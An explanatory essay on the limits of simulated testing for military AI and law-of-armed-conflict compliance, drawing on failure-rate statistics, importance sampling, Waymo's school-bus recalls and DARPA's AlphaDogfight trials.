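# Simulation as a safeguard for rare situations in military AI, and its limits for testing compliance with the law of armed conflict

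## What simulated testing promises and what the law of armed conflict asks

Simulated testing of military artificial intelligence (AI) means running a weapon's software, or software that recommends targets, in a computer-generated world before anyone relies on it in the real one. This world, which engineers call a synthetic environment, includes terrain, weather, forces and people, and supplies the signals that the system's sensors would pick up from them. The main attraction of simulated testing is that it can cover edge cases, situations that are rare or at the limit of what the designers planned for, and in which the system may fail. An army can't fill a real village with civilians and fighters to see whom a drone shoots, but a simulator can stage that scene and run it ten thousand times with different light or crowds.

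Supporters also argue that simulated tests could show ahead of time whether a system lets its users follow the law of armed conflict. The law, also called international humanitarian law, sets the rules on conduct in war. Robert Callahan (2025) makes this argument for the US armed forces in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*. Callahan is a former soldier who works for Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services for AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He imagines an AI system watching a convoy of identical-looking commercial pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Software with a near-perfect score on clean test images may fail here. He proposes testing it against "thousands of ambiguous scenarios" of this kind until it has shown that it can tell military from civilian vehicles with very high confidence. He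 also calls for tests written for the particular mission, teams that try to trick the system into breaking the law, and retesting for as long as the system stays in service.

If trucks carrying fighters look the same as trucks carrying families, no number of pictures of the trucks will distinguish them. A system would need other clues, such as where the convoy started, who got in, or what the passengers carried. In a simulated convoy, whoever writes the scene decides which of those clues go with fighters and which with families. A system could do very well on thousands of such scenes even if it had mostly learned what the scene-writer believes about fighters.

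### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but its military manual contains the same three principles.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities and military objectives. How much of this a machine can do depends on the kind of war. Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that between uniformed armies, distinction is mainly a matter of recognising objects such as tanks, bunkers and ammunition depots. A test can measure this because the tester knows what was in the scene and can count the mistakes. Some mistakes will happen; for example, an anti-tank weapon that listens for heavy engines may take an excavator for an armoured vehicle.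 Where fighters wear no uniform, recognising objects is not enough, because a lookout, or a man who phones in corrections for a mortar crew, may be taking a direct part in hostilities while looking like anyone else on the street. Wood suggests that cautious software would treat all such people as civilians until it has conclusive evidence. A test can measure whether the software held its fire, but it can't determine what evidence should count as conclusive.

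The law also sets no figure for how certain an attacker must be that a target is a military objective. According to Lawfare's comparison of the editions, the 2016 edition of the US Law of War Manual recognised no legal presumption that a person is a civilian. The 2023 edition reversed this. Decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. A practitioner writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that a lawyer cannot apply the presumption without knowing what degree of certainty overcomes it. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single fixed threshold, which it argues does not match how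 forces actually choose targets. So if a developer sets the software to flag a truck at 90 per cent probability, that threshold is the developer's own choice.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the headquarters, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. Wood expects the drone to kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He assumes for the example that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate.

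A simulator could estimate nearly everything in this story, including how many people are in the building at a given hour, how often the drone mistakes a mop for a rifle, and how many people each weapon would kill. But someone has to supply the figure of twenty as a premise. No number of runs would produce it, because it depends on what destroying that headquarters is worth on that day. For some years, American forces did use a numerical ceiling on expected civilian deaths, above which a commander had to ask a superior. Software can follow such a ceiling, and a test can check that it does. But the ceiling determined who had to approve a strike, and a strike below it could still be unlawful.

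Callahan concedes much of this. He writes that no simple accuracy score measures adherence to proportionality. He would instead give the system a scenario with a command post near a school or clinic and see whether it proposes a smaller munition, another angle of attack or a method without explosives, and whether it advises against striking when the harm would be excessive. A tester can count the proposals, but to score the advice against striking, someone must first decide which strikes are excessive, and that is the judgement the test was supposed to examine.

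An engineer would call the mistake over the mop in Wood's example a plain recognition error. For Wood, it is not in itself a breach of the law, because the law binds belligerents and not their equipment. The commander who sends the drone aims at the headquarters, just as he would with the bomb, and expects fewer civilians to die. Wood rejects the objection that the drone, unlike the bomb, singles out a cleaner and shoots her, on the ground that the law assesses the commander's choice. Even if the objection is right, an error count helps a commander judge where he may use a system, since the same count may be tolerable at an isolated barracks and intolerable in a market.

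Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Queguiner takes the article as the main source for the list of precautions an attacker owes. A case from 1999 shows what the word "feasible" has to cover. On 12 April, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a pilot bombed a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia as a passenger train reached it. According to Giugni's teaching case *Grdelica train bombing* (2024), the pilot noticed the train too late to divert the bomb. He then attacked again, aiming at the other end of the bridge, because the bridge still stood. At least ten people died.

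A simulation could test much of this. It could put a train on the line and measure how many seconds before impact the system detects it, whether it can still abort, and whether it looks again before releasing a second weapon. It is harder to test whether the pilot did everything feasible in the seconds he had, and people who studied the strike disagreed about its legality. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed this attack and four others and concluded that none justified an investigation, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal. Amnesty International, in a text reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), thought NATO's explanation suggested that the pilot had understood his mission as destroying the bridge no matter how many civilians died, which would violate distinction and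 proportionality. Amnesty also cited a German newspaper report that NATO had shown the press the cockpit video at three times its real speed, so that the train seemed to rush onto the bridge. A simulation that ran too fast would make a careless attack look unavoidable.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose the tester has settled what counts as a failure. How many clean runs show that failures are rare?

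If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. Engineers use the exact version. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the software library `reliability` calculates that 2,995 trials without a failure are needed.

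To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. A test range running ten realistic trials a day would take more than eight years, while a simulator might finish in a night. This is the best argument for simulation, and the legal difficulties above don't weaken it. If one of the 30,000 trials fails, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester needs roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

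Even at a failure rate of one in 10,000, a targeting tool that handles a thousand cases a day makes a mistake every ten days on average, or 36 or 37 a year. In its first month, it handles 30,000 cases, as many as the entire test. To support a claim of less than one failure a year at that tempo, the tester would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure. Depending on the tool, a failure could be a wrong label that an analyst corrects or a missile that hits the wrong truck.

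An overall failure rate can also hide failures in the cases that matter. If ambiguous convoys make up one case in a thousand, a random sample of 30,000 trials contains about thirty of them, and thirty clean results show only that the failure rate *in ambiguous convoys* is below about 10 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups of patients in the same way. Callahan's proposal makes good sense here, because 3,000 trials with ambiguous convoys and no failures would lower that bound from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That is still some way short of the "extremely high degree of confidence" he promises, but it is far more assurance than any field exercise could provide.

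The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester notices a failure when it happens. Simulation makes all three conditions harder to meet. If the system's mistake is related to the trucks, a thousand versions of one convoy under different clouds are closer to one trial than to a thousand. On noticing failures, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that anyone who reads "no adverse effects" ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

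Some statisticians would object to starting from zero knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines a test record without failures with prior knowledge of the likely failure rate. For a missile fuse similar to ones used for decades, that could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Much less is known in advance about a new neural network in a new war, and a confident starting assumption would influence the estimated failure rate more than the test results would.

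### From the simulated rate to the real one

The condition that trials resemble real use deserves a formula of its own. Let s stand for a situation, p(s) for how often the system meets it in reality, and f(s) for how often the system fails in it. (This p(s) is a frequency of situations, unlike the plain p above.) Adding up over all situations gives

real failure rate = Σ p(s) × f(s)

A simulation has its own frequencies, q(s), and its own failure rates, g(s), so it measures something else:

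simulated failure rate = Σ q(s) × g(s)

Running more trials makes the second number more precise. It does not move it towards the first.

An invented example shows how far a simulated failure rate can fall below the real one. In real use, 99 per cent of the vehicles a system meets are ordinary, and it fails with one in 100,000 of them. The other 1 per cent are ambiguous trucks, and it fails with one in 50 of those. Its overall failure rate is about 21 in 100,000. In the simulator, only one vehicle in a thousand is an ambiguous truck, and the simulator renders these trucks so clearly that the system fails with only one in 200. The simulated failure rate is therefore 1.5 in 100,000, fourteen times too low. Correcting only the frequency of ambiguous trucks raises it to 6 in 100,000, and correcting only the images raises it to 3. Correcting both gives the real rate of 21.

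Four questions follow for any simulated test, and three of them can be read straight off the formulas.

If nobody thought to include an important situation s in the simulation, q(s) is zero and s drops out of the sum, however many times the simulation runs. *Omnia* (Habib and Petruzzelli, 2025), a company's proposal for training humanoid military robots, promises exposure to "millions" of simulated scenarios, including rare and dangerous ones. It also lists as a risk that even very large synthetic data sets can miss rare conditions, such as an unusual street layout.

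Testers should deliberately make hard cases more common in simulation than they are in reality. Importance sampling, which runs rare events more often than they occur and then weights the results back to their real frequency, can estimate the real failure rate from such a test, but only if someone knows that frequency. In war, the real frequency p(s) is hard to know because the enemy can change it. Fighters who learn which vehicles the software ignores will start to drive them. Callahan's library of the hardest situations is therefore best understood as a stress test, which is good for finding failures but does not by itself show how often they will occur in use. He also calls for continuous retesting with field data, which would help with changing frequencies, though the data arrive after the first mistakes.

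Simulated sensors and people may not behave like real ones. The resulting difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap, which in the formulas is the difference between g(s) and f(s). Habib and Petruzzelli call it their primary concern, and say their models may lack dust, extreme weather and enemy countermeasures. They also cite cases where training in simulation carried over to the real world. An object detector trained only on randomised synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and four-legged robots walked on real ground with controllers trained entirely in a simulator. Both results concern physics, which a simulator can copy from known laws. Programmers have no comparable laws for how a family in a pickup truck behaves when it hears a drone. Armed forces try to limit the gap through validation and accreditation,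 which means showing that a simulation matches reality well enough for a stated use and then officially accepting it for that use.

Both f and g count failures, so someone has to define failure and decide whether the system passed. Testers call whatever supplies the verdict a test oracle. In a simulator the obvious oracle is the scene file, which records that truck 3 carries fighters and truck 4 a family. The file is convenient, but it is the wrong legal standard. Under the Rendulic rule, which Wood traces to a war crimes case after the Second World War, commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Judged by the scene file, a system that strikes truck 3 on a hunch would pass, although the attack had no lawful basis. It would fail if it struck truck 4 when every available sign pointed to fighters, although a human commander might have acted lawfully on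 the same information. A better oracle would have to be based on what the evidence supported. Lawyers or officers would then have to write the answers scene by scene, and they will sometimes disagree, as they did over Grdelica. The verdict could fall to the supplier, to the armed force that wants the system, or to the lawyers who carry out the legal check of new weapons that Article 36 of the Protocol requires of its parties, and these groups have different reasons to find a failure.

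### Training and testing in the same simulator

Simulators can be used to train a system or to test it, and the two are easy to confuse. In training, the system adjusts until it does well on the simulated scenes, while in testing it stays fixed and the scenes measure its performance. Habib and Petruzzelli write mostly about training, and Callahan mostly about testing. The hope behind "millions of scenarios" differs between the two uses, because training on a million scenes may well make a system better but doesn't show how good it has become.

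Using the same simulator for training and testing can hide the simulator's mistakes. Suppose its programmers made every truck that carries fighters sit slightly lower on its wheels, because they assumed a load of weapons. In training, the system learns to rely on this difference because it is the easiest clue available. The testers then generate ten thousand new scenes, and the system sorts them almost perfectly because the simulator gives the new trucks the same low suspension. On a real road, however, a low truck might belong to a farmer carrying cement. In the formulas, training has lowered g(s) but left f(s) unchanged, and the test result improves as the system learns the simulator's mistake.

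Holding back some scenes for testing, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help here because those scenes come from the same source as the training scenes. Habib and Petruzzelli list overfitting to synthetic scenes as a risk, and their proposals include generating adversarial scenes. If the same pipeline generates these, they will be based on the same assumptions about trucks. The other proposals, mixing in real data and checking results in the field, do address the problem. A test simulator built by a separate team would too, provided that team did not base its picture of the enemy on the same intelligence file.

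## Automated driving: how rare events are made frequent in simulation

Developers of driverless cars have made the best-documented attempt to make rare events frequent in simulation. Researchers have published several of the methods in full, the cars now carry passengers in American cities, and a public regulator collects reports of incidents. Readers can therefore trace the methods from theory to use on public roads, although the companies keep many details private.

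### Why road miles were not enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of automated cars would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the 3/p rule, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would require about 96 observed deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that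 a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

It could be impossible to measure driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

Ten years later, driving 275 million miles now looks feasible. Waymo (2026), a sister company of Google, reports that its driverless cars had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimated that they were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years.

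But the calculation only works if neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a passage quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list. Waymo regularly releases new software. A version that stays on the road for two months gathers fewer than 20 million miles, and the miles driven by earlier versions count as evidence about it only to the extent that it behaves like them. A simulator has an advantage here because a developer can run each new version through all the old scenes before releasing it.

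### Searching for the likeliest failure

Aviation engineers had a similar problem with ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system fails so rarely that random simulated encounters nearly always end with the two aircraft passing safely. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues published a method called adaptive stress testing, which replaces the random encounters with a directed search for failures.

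Normally the simulator draws chance events at every step, such as how quickly the pilot responds, whether the other aircraft turns, and how much noise there is in the sensor readings. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses these events instead. It simulates an encounter and receives a score, which is high if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise, the farther apart the aircraft stayed, the lower the score. Improbable events also lower the score, because the algorithm adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the simulator's model gives to each event, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The algorithm then returns to the most promising early choices and tries new continuations. After many encounters, the result is the most likely path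 to a near mid-air collision that the search has found.

In an invented example, one path requires a pilot to ignore the warning altogether, which happens once in 100,000 encounters. Another requires a pilot to respond five seconds late (1 in 100) while the other aircraft unexpectedly levels off (1 in 50). If the two events are independent, the second path has a probability of 1 in 5,000, so the search ranks it higher. Engineers would want to see that path first, since it is 20 times as likely to occur in service.

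Like any stress test, the method finds a failure and the events that led to it, but doesn't give a failure rate. Other paths may also end in collisions, and calculating the rate would require finding them all and adding up their probabilities. A search that finds no failures may have missed them. The ranking also depends on the model of the pilot. If the programmers made late responses too rare, the search will rank the wrong failure as most likely.

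In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a related search on cars, without any penalty for improbability. A neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 actions for each vehicle: a lane change to either side or one of 31 settings for braking and accelerating. It received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, the network learned nothing, because almost all of its experience was free of danger. The researchers then removed the 99.3 per cent of time steps in which no crash was near and trained the network on the rest, and it learned to cause crashes. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, object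 that such searches need millions of rounds of training and a complicated scoring rule.

### Weighting rare events back to their real frequency

A tester who wants a failure rate can use importance sampling, which gives each run a weight:

weight = real probability of the event / simulated probability of the event

Take an event that occurs on one real trip in 100,000, say a truck dropping a ladder in front of the car. The tester puts it into one simulated trip in ten. Each of these runs has a weight of (1/100,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/10,000. If the car crashes in half of them, crashes occur in 5 per cent of all runs, and

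estimated failure rate = 0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million

Ten thousand runs of this kind contain about 1,000 ladders and 500 crashes, enough to place the estimate between roughly 4.6 and 5.4 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand ordinary runs would probably contain no ladder, and the tester would need about 105 million of them to reach the same precision.

But if ladders really fall on one trip in 10,000, the correct weight is 1/1,000 and the real failure rate is 50 in a million, ten times the estimate. More runs would only make the tester more certain of the wrong number. After a million runs, the tester would place the rate between 4.96 and 5.04 in a million. The runs measure only what the car does when a ladder falls, so the tester has to find out on real roads how often ladders fall.

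The runs without a ladder are slightly less common in the simulator than in reality, so each also gets a weight, of about 1.1. If the car crashes in just one of these 9,000 runs, for a reason nobody expected, that crash adds 111 in a million to the estimate, more than twenty times the contribution of all 500 ladder crashes. Importance sampling works well when the tester has correctly guessed which situations are dangerous, but it will usually miss a rare fault that nobody expected. A fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in 100,000 has a better than 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 9,000 runs, and the tester would then report 5 crashes per million trips when the real figure is about 15.

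Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make that guess. They used recordings of human driving to build simulated traffic in which dangerous manoeuvres are as rare as in the recordings. Then they gave the network control over some of the other cars. These cars mostly drive naturally, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it has learned. After each crash, the program calculates the weight by dividing the probability of that whole sequence in natural traffic by its probability in the altered traffic. In training, the network received a higher score when the weighted estimate varied less from run to run.

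In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in natural traffic and in 3.21 of every thousand in the altered traffic, about 20,000 times as often. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million runs in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the altered traffic, some 2,100 times fewer. The number of runs fell by less than the crash rate rose because the crashes are weighted unequally, and a few with large weights can dominate the estimate. Across all their experiments, they report that the method was between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster. They also tried it with a real car on two test tracks, where the car's software reacted to virtual traffic as if the traffic were real.

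The researchers also tried a version in which the network learned from the traffic it was steering. Crashes became steadily more frequent during training, as intended, but the estimated crash rate came out too low. The researchers could see the error because they had also run about 234 million ordinary tests. A developer who adopts the method to avoid running those tests would have nothing to compare the estimate with.

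Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, by which they mean that the method gives, on average, the same crash rate as their simulation of natural traffic. They take that simulation to represent the real world because they built it entirely from recorded driving. This is reasonable for a highway in ordinary conditions, but less so for anything the recordings missed. People may also drive differently around a car with nobody in it.

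### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Both methods only rearrange events that the simulator already contains. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Hodge and colleagues explain that a developer can test known dangerous situations directly, but must also look for unknown ones.

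Hodge and colleagues' own proposal uses language models to generate scenes. One model writes a scene from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. A second model criticises the scene, and a simulator runs the improved version. If the scene exposes a weakness, the program writes more like it. Otherwise, it tries something new. In simulated tests with obstacles and waypoints, this method found more edge cases than simpler ways of generating scenes. The scenes still depend on the language model's training text, so the method is likely to miss situations that no text describes.

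In February 2026, Waymo announced a more ambitious tool, the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates a driving scene as the car moves through it. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Further training taught it to produce the output of Waymo's cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded there.

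Waymo uses the model to simulate events its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. It also replays real drives with a different decision, for instance to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The company says its software has driven billions of virtual miles. It describes the simulated scenes both as practice for the cars and as a stricter safety benchmark, so the difference between training and testing matters here too.

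The model makes it much less likely that an important situation is missing because Waymo never recorded it. However, it doesn't show how often the situation occurs, because people film tornadoes far more readily than empty roads, and the videos used to train Genie 3 reflect that. The realism of the generated sensor signals is harder to judge from outside Waymo. For example, Waymo derives the lidar view of an elephant from knowledge that the model gained from two-dimensional video. An engineer could check this view against a lidar scan of a real elephant, but checking a tornado would be harder. Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of how well the generated scenes match real ones.

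Outsiders rarely get such measurements. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 academic studies on finding or creating edge cases for driving, 80 of which aimed at safety testing. It notes that the leading companies keep much of their method secret for competitive reasons.

### The school buses

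In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a Texas law that requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus showing its stop signals to stop and remain stopped. The requirement is very clear for a legal rule, and school buses are common.

Waymo explained the cause in its defect report to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo counted twelve citations resulting from this behaviour between 25 September and 14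 November, and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall in December.

In Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children getting off, and then along its left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

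The recall report does not mention simulation, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Waymo had simulated a car waiting at a school bus with the new prediction software. Waymo may have done so and still missed the fault, because the car moved off in response to what it predicted about the bus, and a simulated bus that only stands still might not trigger the same prediction. The report shows that a feature that had caused no known trouble of this kind became dangerous when engineers changed another part of the software. In the failure-rate formula, that change raised f(s) for one situation, so miles driven before the change were no longer evidence about f(s) in that situation.

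Twelve citations in seven weeks, at two million miles a week, come to about one for every 1.2 million miles, although citations surely undercount the incidents. A random sample of simulated driving could easily miss a fault that rare. A few thousand simulated school-bus stops would have had a much better chance of finding it, if the simulated buses behaved realistically. Testers should therefore oversample routine situations as well as hard ones.

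The test oracle, which decides what counts as a failure, matters at least as much. Feng and colleagues count crashes as failures, and by that standard all twelve encounters were successes. Waymo's question about whether the car could safely have gone ahead has the same weakness, because going ahead at the school buses caused no collision but was still illegal. The company's crash record is good. Shimanuki and colleagues cite its own analysis of 22 million miles, in which its cars had 73 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in similar places. A system can cause very little harm and still break a rule that exists to prevent harm, and a simulator will detect this only if someone has programmed it to check the rule.

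The update did not end the violations. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo had finished installing it, an NHTSA official asked the company about a letter from the Austin school district. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the letter listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school.

An incident in January 2026 had a different immediate cause, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop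 arms. To catch this error in simulation, testers would have had to model the assistant as well as the car, including the picture on the assistant's screen and the chance of a wrong answer. The same applies to any military system whose safety case relies on a person approving its recommendations.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported violations came after the date Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Human drivers also break this rule. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that January morning, and School Bus Fleet reports that the district recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by people. Waymo's safety board looked at how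 often human drivers commit this offence before it decided on the recall. The company, the school district and the regulator could therefore judge the same car differently, depending on whether they compared it with other drivers or with the rule.

Other recalls followed in 2026, all involving more ordinary situations than a lion. Three months after Waymo had shown its simulated flood, it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. This doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong about floods, because success in a submerged cul-de-sac is little evidence that a car can handle a sheet of water across a fast road. The July recall concerned freeway construction zones. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter these zones at speed because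 they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in late November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### What driving has and war lacks

Importance sampling requires the real probability of a rare event. Waymo can look up how many stopped school buses its cars meet in a million miles and correct its simulator if the simulated rate is wrong. Armed forces have no comparable record of how often a pickup truck near a front line carries a family. Combat data from Ukraine help, but they describe one war, and the next may be fought among different people with different vehicles.

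Driving also has rules that stay the same from one trip to the next, and a programmer can often write them down. A car that passes an extended stop arm has failed. The signals can be hard to recognise, as the remote assistant showed, but afterwards nobody needs to argue about what the rule required. Proportionality has no comparably clear boundary between compliance and violation.

The lack of an enemy on the roads may matter most. How badly a car handles ladders has no effect on how often they fall onto the road. But an opponent who noticed that the car crashes at half the ladders it meets would start dropping them. If he did so on one trip in a hundred, the failure rate would rise from 5 in a million trips to 5 in a thousand, with no change to the car.

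The same problem affects the method of Feng and colleagues. Their weights heavily discount dangerous manoeuvres because ordinary drivers hardly ever attempt them, which is correct for traffic, but an enemy attempts them on purpose. In their highway experiment, the car crashed in 3.21 of every thousand runs before weighting, and weighting reduced this to the natural rate of 1.58 in 10 million. The unweighted figure would be the better guide against a determined opponent, but even that could be too low, because the researchers trained the simulated drivers to make the estimate efficient rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

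## Air combat: an AI pilot trained in simulation and the F-35's test simulator

Unlike driving, air combat involves a determined enemy, but it is otherwise better suited to simulation. Engineers have measured for decades how an F-16 climbs and turns, the sky is nearly empty, and a dogfight needs only two aircraft. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) trained software in a simulator and then used it to fly a real jet. The F-35 programme built a simulator for the harder job of testing a fighter against air defences that no test range could stage.

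### The AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to find out how far pilots could come to trust software in combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account of the competition that opened the programme. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, wrote the practice opponents and evaluated the entries. Eight teams took part, from a university institute to Lockheed Martin. In the final, in August 2020, a small company called Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger.

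APL used self-play to simulate a clever enemy. The best of its practice opponents learned by fighting frozen copies of its earlier versions, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, APL added a copy of it to the collection and continued training. Unlike recorded traffic, which contains only what drivers have already done, self-play can produce attacks that no pilot has tried.

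*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by Lockheed Martin's team, describes the rules of the fight. The program received the state of both aircraft and set its own controls 50 times per simulated second. The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone in front of the attacker's nose, and it did more damage at shorter range. A pilot or program lost by running out of health or dropping below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

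The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, without any sensor noise. This is a large advantage because the cone is so narrow. At 3,000 feet it is about 105 feet across, so an error of 60 feet in the opponent's position could make the program miss. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the trials. They tried to give Banger the same information on his display, but he had to read it while flying in a virtual-reality headset. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the eight programs, points out that fighter pilots don't typically train that way.

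Heron's program won mostly by flying at its opponent head-on and scoring as the two aircraft met. GTRI calls this difficult and not typical of fighter pilots. In a real aircraft it risks a collision, and according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The tactic worked under the simulator's rules, but the teams trained their programs in the same simulator used to score them, so the score can't show whether the tactic would work with a real gun and imperfect sensors.

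Five wins are also a small sample. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the program would win more than about 55 per cent of such fights. Banger was still adapting, and in the last fight he survived the early head-on passes before losing. But Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course five times out of five, so the programs' success is unlikely to be luck.

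Daniel Javorsek, the colonel in charge of the DARPA programme, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. During the broadcast, DARPA officials said that AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

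### The X-62A flights

DARPA skipped a planned phase of flights on small drones, saving a year or more, and moved the software straight to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, three companies and APL each flew their own software on it, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He said the differences were to be expected but did not describe them.

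The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Over those flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but the figure does not measure the sim-to-real gap because Kohler does not separate changes that corrected for the simulator's errors from changes that added new functions.

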